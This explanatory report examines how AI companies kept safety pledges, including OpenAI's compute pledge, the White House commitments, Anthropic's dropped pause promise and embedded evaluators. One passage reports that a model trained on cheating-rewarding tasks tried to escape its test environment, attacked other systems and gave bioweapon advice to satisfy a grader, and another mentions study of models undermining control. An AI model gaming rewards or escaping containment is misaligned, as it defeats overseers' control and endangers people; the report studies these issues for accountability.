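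Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that by August 2024 nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His figure is not a company record, and he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders. Some of the researchers may have continued similar work elsewhere, so their departures were not necessarily a loss to the field.

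### What might have made the pledge binding

Kahn's sources believed that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. He lost that influence in November 2023, after he voted as a member of OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five of the sources said that the shortage then grew worse. Campbell was also concerned that the new directors had less experience of safety than those they replaced.

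One source disagreed about the timing and said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse. But if the shortage began while Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board, his protection was not enough even when he held both positions. His position may also have been weaker than it looked, which matters because a promise that depends on one executive lasts only as long as that person's standing. He confirmed in court that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore already considering Altman's removal when the two of them committed the company to the pledge.

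A penalty for breaking the pledge would have remained in force after Sutskever left. OpenAI did suffer some damage when the story came out, including bad publicity, the senators' questions and the loss of Leike, who had listed compute among his grievances. But this damage came ten months after the announcement, when the company had already enjoyed the goodwill and used the chips for something else. It also happened only because people who risked losing their shares were willing to talk.

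Regularly published figures would have brought that moment forward. If an outside auditor had reported each quarter what share of compute went to superintelligence alignment, the first report could have appeared in autumn 2023, while Sutskever and the old board were still in place. Recruits could have used it to decide whether to join. Even a rough figure, like Anthropic's estimate of its own safety share, would have shown whether the share was closer to 2 percent or 20 percent.

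An auditor would still have needed to know what OpenAI owed. If the auditor had reported that the team received 2 percent in the first year, the company could have replied that most of the compute would come in the fourth. A fine would have had the same problem, because no court or arbitrator could have determined the size of the shortfall. The lack of a definite amount and timetable was therefore probably the pledge's most serious flaw. OpenAI allocated compute every quarter, and without a quarterly amount the team had nothing definite to claim when product teams wanted the same chips.

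However, a precise number would not have changed what OpenAI wanted. The managers who refused the team's requests must have known that it was using far less than a fifth of the 2023 compute, whichever way they counted. The vague wording probably did less to cause those refusals than to give the company a plausible answer to anyone who objected.

A stronger pledge could have supplied the missing features by promising 20 units in each of the four years to researchers working only on superintelligence alignment, requiring an auditor to publish the figures, and giving any shortfall to outside researchers as computing credits. If the team had received 2 units in the first year, OpenAI would have owed the other 18 to universities and non-profits. The company would then have kept no extra compute by denying it to its own team, and some of the research could have gone ahead elsewhere. The credits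 would also have addressed a fair objection to the original figure, that a team of about 25 people might not have used so many chips well.

A company might be unwilling to sign such a pledge, and nobody could have forced OpenAI to in 2023. But recruits and the public could at least have judged from a refusal how much the 20 percent was worth. The actual pledge covers four years, ending in July 2027, so OpenAI can still argue that it has time to keep it. If its compute had tripled every year, as in the illustration, it could provide all 20 units of the smallest version in the final year with less than 1 percent of its compute at that point.

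## Other company pledges and how they were kept

OpenAI's compute pledge is one of many promises that AI companies have made about safety since 2023. Some are promises of money, staff or compute. Others concern conduct, such as holding a model back until its safeguards are ready. Promises about conduct can also lead to safety research. If a company has promised not to release a model without a certain safeguard, and each month's delay would cost it $500 million, research that finished the safeguard three months sooner would be worth $1.5 billion to the company, but only if it intended to keep its word.

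### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the month of OpenAI's pledge, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies' research commitment was "generally" to advance AI safety research, empower their trust and safety teams, advance privacy and protect children. They did not promise any particular amount of money, staff or compute.

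Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, four of them about the research commitment. A company earned a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

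| Company | Overall score | Research commitment | Point for advancing AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 75% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 100% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 75% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| IBM | 53% | 50% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Salesforce | 50% | 75% | Yes |
| Palantir | 47% | 50% | No |
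| Cohere | 43% | 50% | Yes |
| Scale AI | 40% | 25% | Yes |
| Adobe | 37% | 25% | No |
| Inflection | 37% | 50% | No |
| Stability AI | 37% | 25% | No |
| Apple | 13% | 50% | Yes |

The average was 53 percent overall and 55 percent for the research commitment. (The paper's text gives lower overall scores for Palantir and Scale AI than its charts do. The table follows the charts, which match the reported average.)

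The research score is a poor guide to how much safety research a company does. Anthropic publishes a good deal of it but scored the same as Apple because it missed the points for privacy and for trust and safety teams. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing safety research, but a small programme earns the same point as a large one. The scoring comes closest to measuring resources in the point for trust and safety teams, which required evidence that the company gave its team enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it.

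Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, so a company may have scored low because it disclosed little. Most of the 16 companies, for example, scored zero on protecting their models' weights, an area where publishing the details could help a thief. A company could also break a promise and still score well. Because the researchers excluded press reports, the accounts of Superalignment's missing compute could not lower the score of OpenAI, which ranked first.

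The scores also don't show what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to what the White House asked for. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did differently because of it.

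### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made a more definite promise in late 2023, when they and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, earlier that year. The fund has made two rounds of grants. The second gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025.

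The donors appear to have kept this promise. Like the $10 million grant programme OpenAI announced in December 2023, it was easier to check than a pledge of internal compute, but also small.

Some of the work might have gone ahead without the fund. The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which examines whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Developers need tests like this for their own safety policies, so one of them might have paid for it eventually. Sharing one test is still cheaper than developing four. Developers had less reason to pay for a University of Toronto project on how sanctions could regulate groups of AI agents. First-round grants were limited to research on models already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. That ruled out tests of unreleased models, which outsiders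 find hardest to study.

The Meridian Institute originally ran the fund independently of the companies. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund. The Forum now manages grants for research that may embarrass its members. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles to safety research.

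### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model with each capability would need. According to the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

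Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. The first was that telling when a model had crossed a threshold was much harder than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The second reason was slow government action on safety. The third was that one company might be unable to build some safeguards alone, such as defences against the most capable state hackers. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

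In Gan's racing model, slowing one developer did far less good than slowing all three, which gives some support to the argument that a lone pause achieves little. But rivals and uncertain tests were foreseeable in 2023, when a promise to pause was attractive partly because it seemed to hold regardless of them. Anthropic had met the policy's requirements at what it calls reasonable cost, but it dropped the promise to pause before reaching the levels where keeping it might have been very expensive.

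The policy may still have produced safety research while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with pushing the company to develop better classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs to block help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it is somewhat more credible because the same post admits that other parts of the plan failed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But the change reduces the incentive to develop the next ones, since Anthropic no longer has to delay a model when a safeguard is missing.

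A pledge seen as broken may make other promises less valuable. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitment, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. To earn goodwill from its next pledge, a company may have to offer stronger evidence that it will follow through.

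In place of the pause, Anthropic has published a list of safety goals and promised to grade its own progress. One goal is to start ambitious information security research projects, but the goal sets no minimum budget, so a very small project could meet it. Anthropic also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

These reports can reveal failures. The one published in August 2026 disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had been off in 133 million chats involving contractors, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They were off for this group from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced them, until April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic had described the classifiers as a success of its policy. The public learned of the problem only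 after it had ended, but might never have learned of it without the report.

### Product engineers on security work

In April 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced the move in August, after most of the work was over.

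The move was a sacrifice, because the engineers would otherwise have been building products. But most of the results listed in the post are ordinary security engineering, such as blocking outgoing internet traffic and letting fewer accounts reach model weights. These measures make a catastrophe less likely without adding much to what researchers know. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect its models from theft. The only source for the numbers is Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported them as a company statement.

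The same post describes some work that clearly was safety research. Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating, to find out whether flawed training tasks had contributed to incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Other developers can use this finding, but it did not result from a pledge, since the incidents had given Anthropic a strong reason of its own to investigate.

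### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent evaluation.

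Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That would be an average of at least $200 million a year from each, far more than the AI Safety Fund. But an expectation is weaker than a commitment, and "capacity" could include training consultants whom Accenture then hires out to other clients. To check whether the companies follow through, outsiders would need yearly spending figures and a definition of what spending counts.

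Accenture's independence is also in doubt. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closer to what Amodei promised. By mid-October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions, and can tell readers whether they think a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. In Global Security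 Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the comparison is unflattering because banks get whole teams of inspectors.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

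This falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

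Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. A modest agreement among many companies can give one of them a way to retreat from a stronger promise it made alone. But the accord also brings some outside assessment to companies that might not have offered it on their own.

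Outsiders found this shortfall much faster than the one at Superalignment, where journalists needed ten months and anonymous sources to show how little compute the team had received. Here the assessors had negotiated the right to explain their terms publicly, so they could do it on the day of the announcement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right an essential part of the agreement.

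Embedded evaluation probably adds safety research that grants alone could not produce. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to gain from this argument, but outsiders clearly can't study a training run they can't see. The gain in research is smaller than the number of evaluators suggests, because the companies are drawing on the same small group of specialists, and most of the evaluators already worked on safety and had to put other projects aside. Apollo, SecureBio and Faculty (the Accenture business leading the work at Anthropic) had all received grants from the AI Safety Fund.

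### What pledges can do that laws cannot

Speed is the clearest advantage of a pledge. METR had begun work inside Anthropic less than five weeks after Amodei's promise, while the Alignment Project took more than six months to choose its grants. A company can also change a pledge that turns out badly. Nobody yet knows how much access evaluators need or who should pay them, so a detailed law passed in 2026 might have locked in the wrong arrangement. Lawmakers will be able to compare the different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI.

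Pledges can also influence laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Anthropic believes that such policies helped shape rules in California, New York and the European Union. Those rules require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, so a company can no longer simply stop publishing them when competition increases. But publishing a plan was one of the less demanding parts of Anthropic's policy. The promise to pause gave the company a much stronger reason to finish its safety research on time, but it remained voluntary and did not last.

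Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Embedded evaluators could help. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information, such as how the company uses compute, is too commercially sensitive to publish, and that giving evaluators deep access is meant to make up for this. An evaluator with that access could check a pledge like OpenAI's 20 percent without revealing the company's total compute, provided the company had first said exactly how much compute it would commit and by when.
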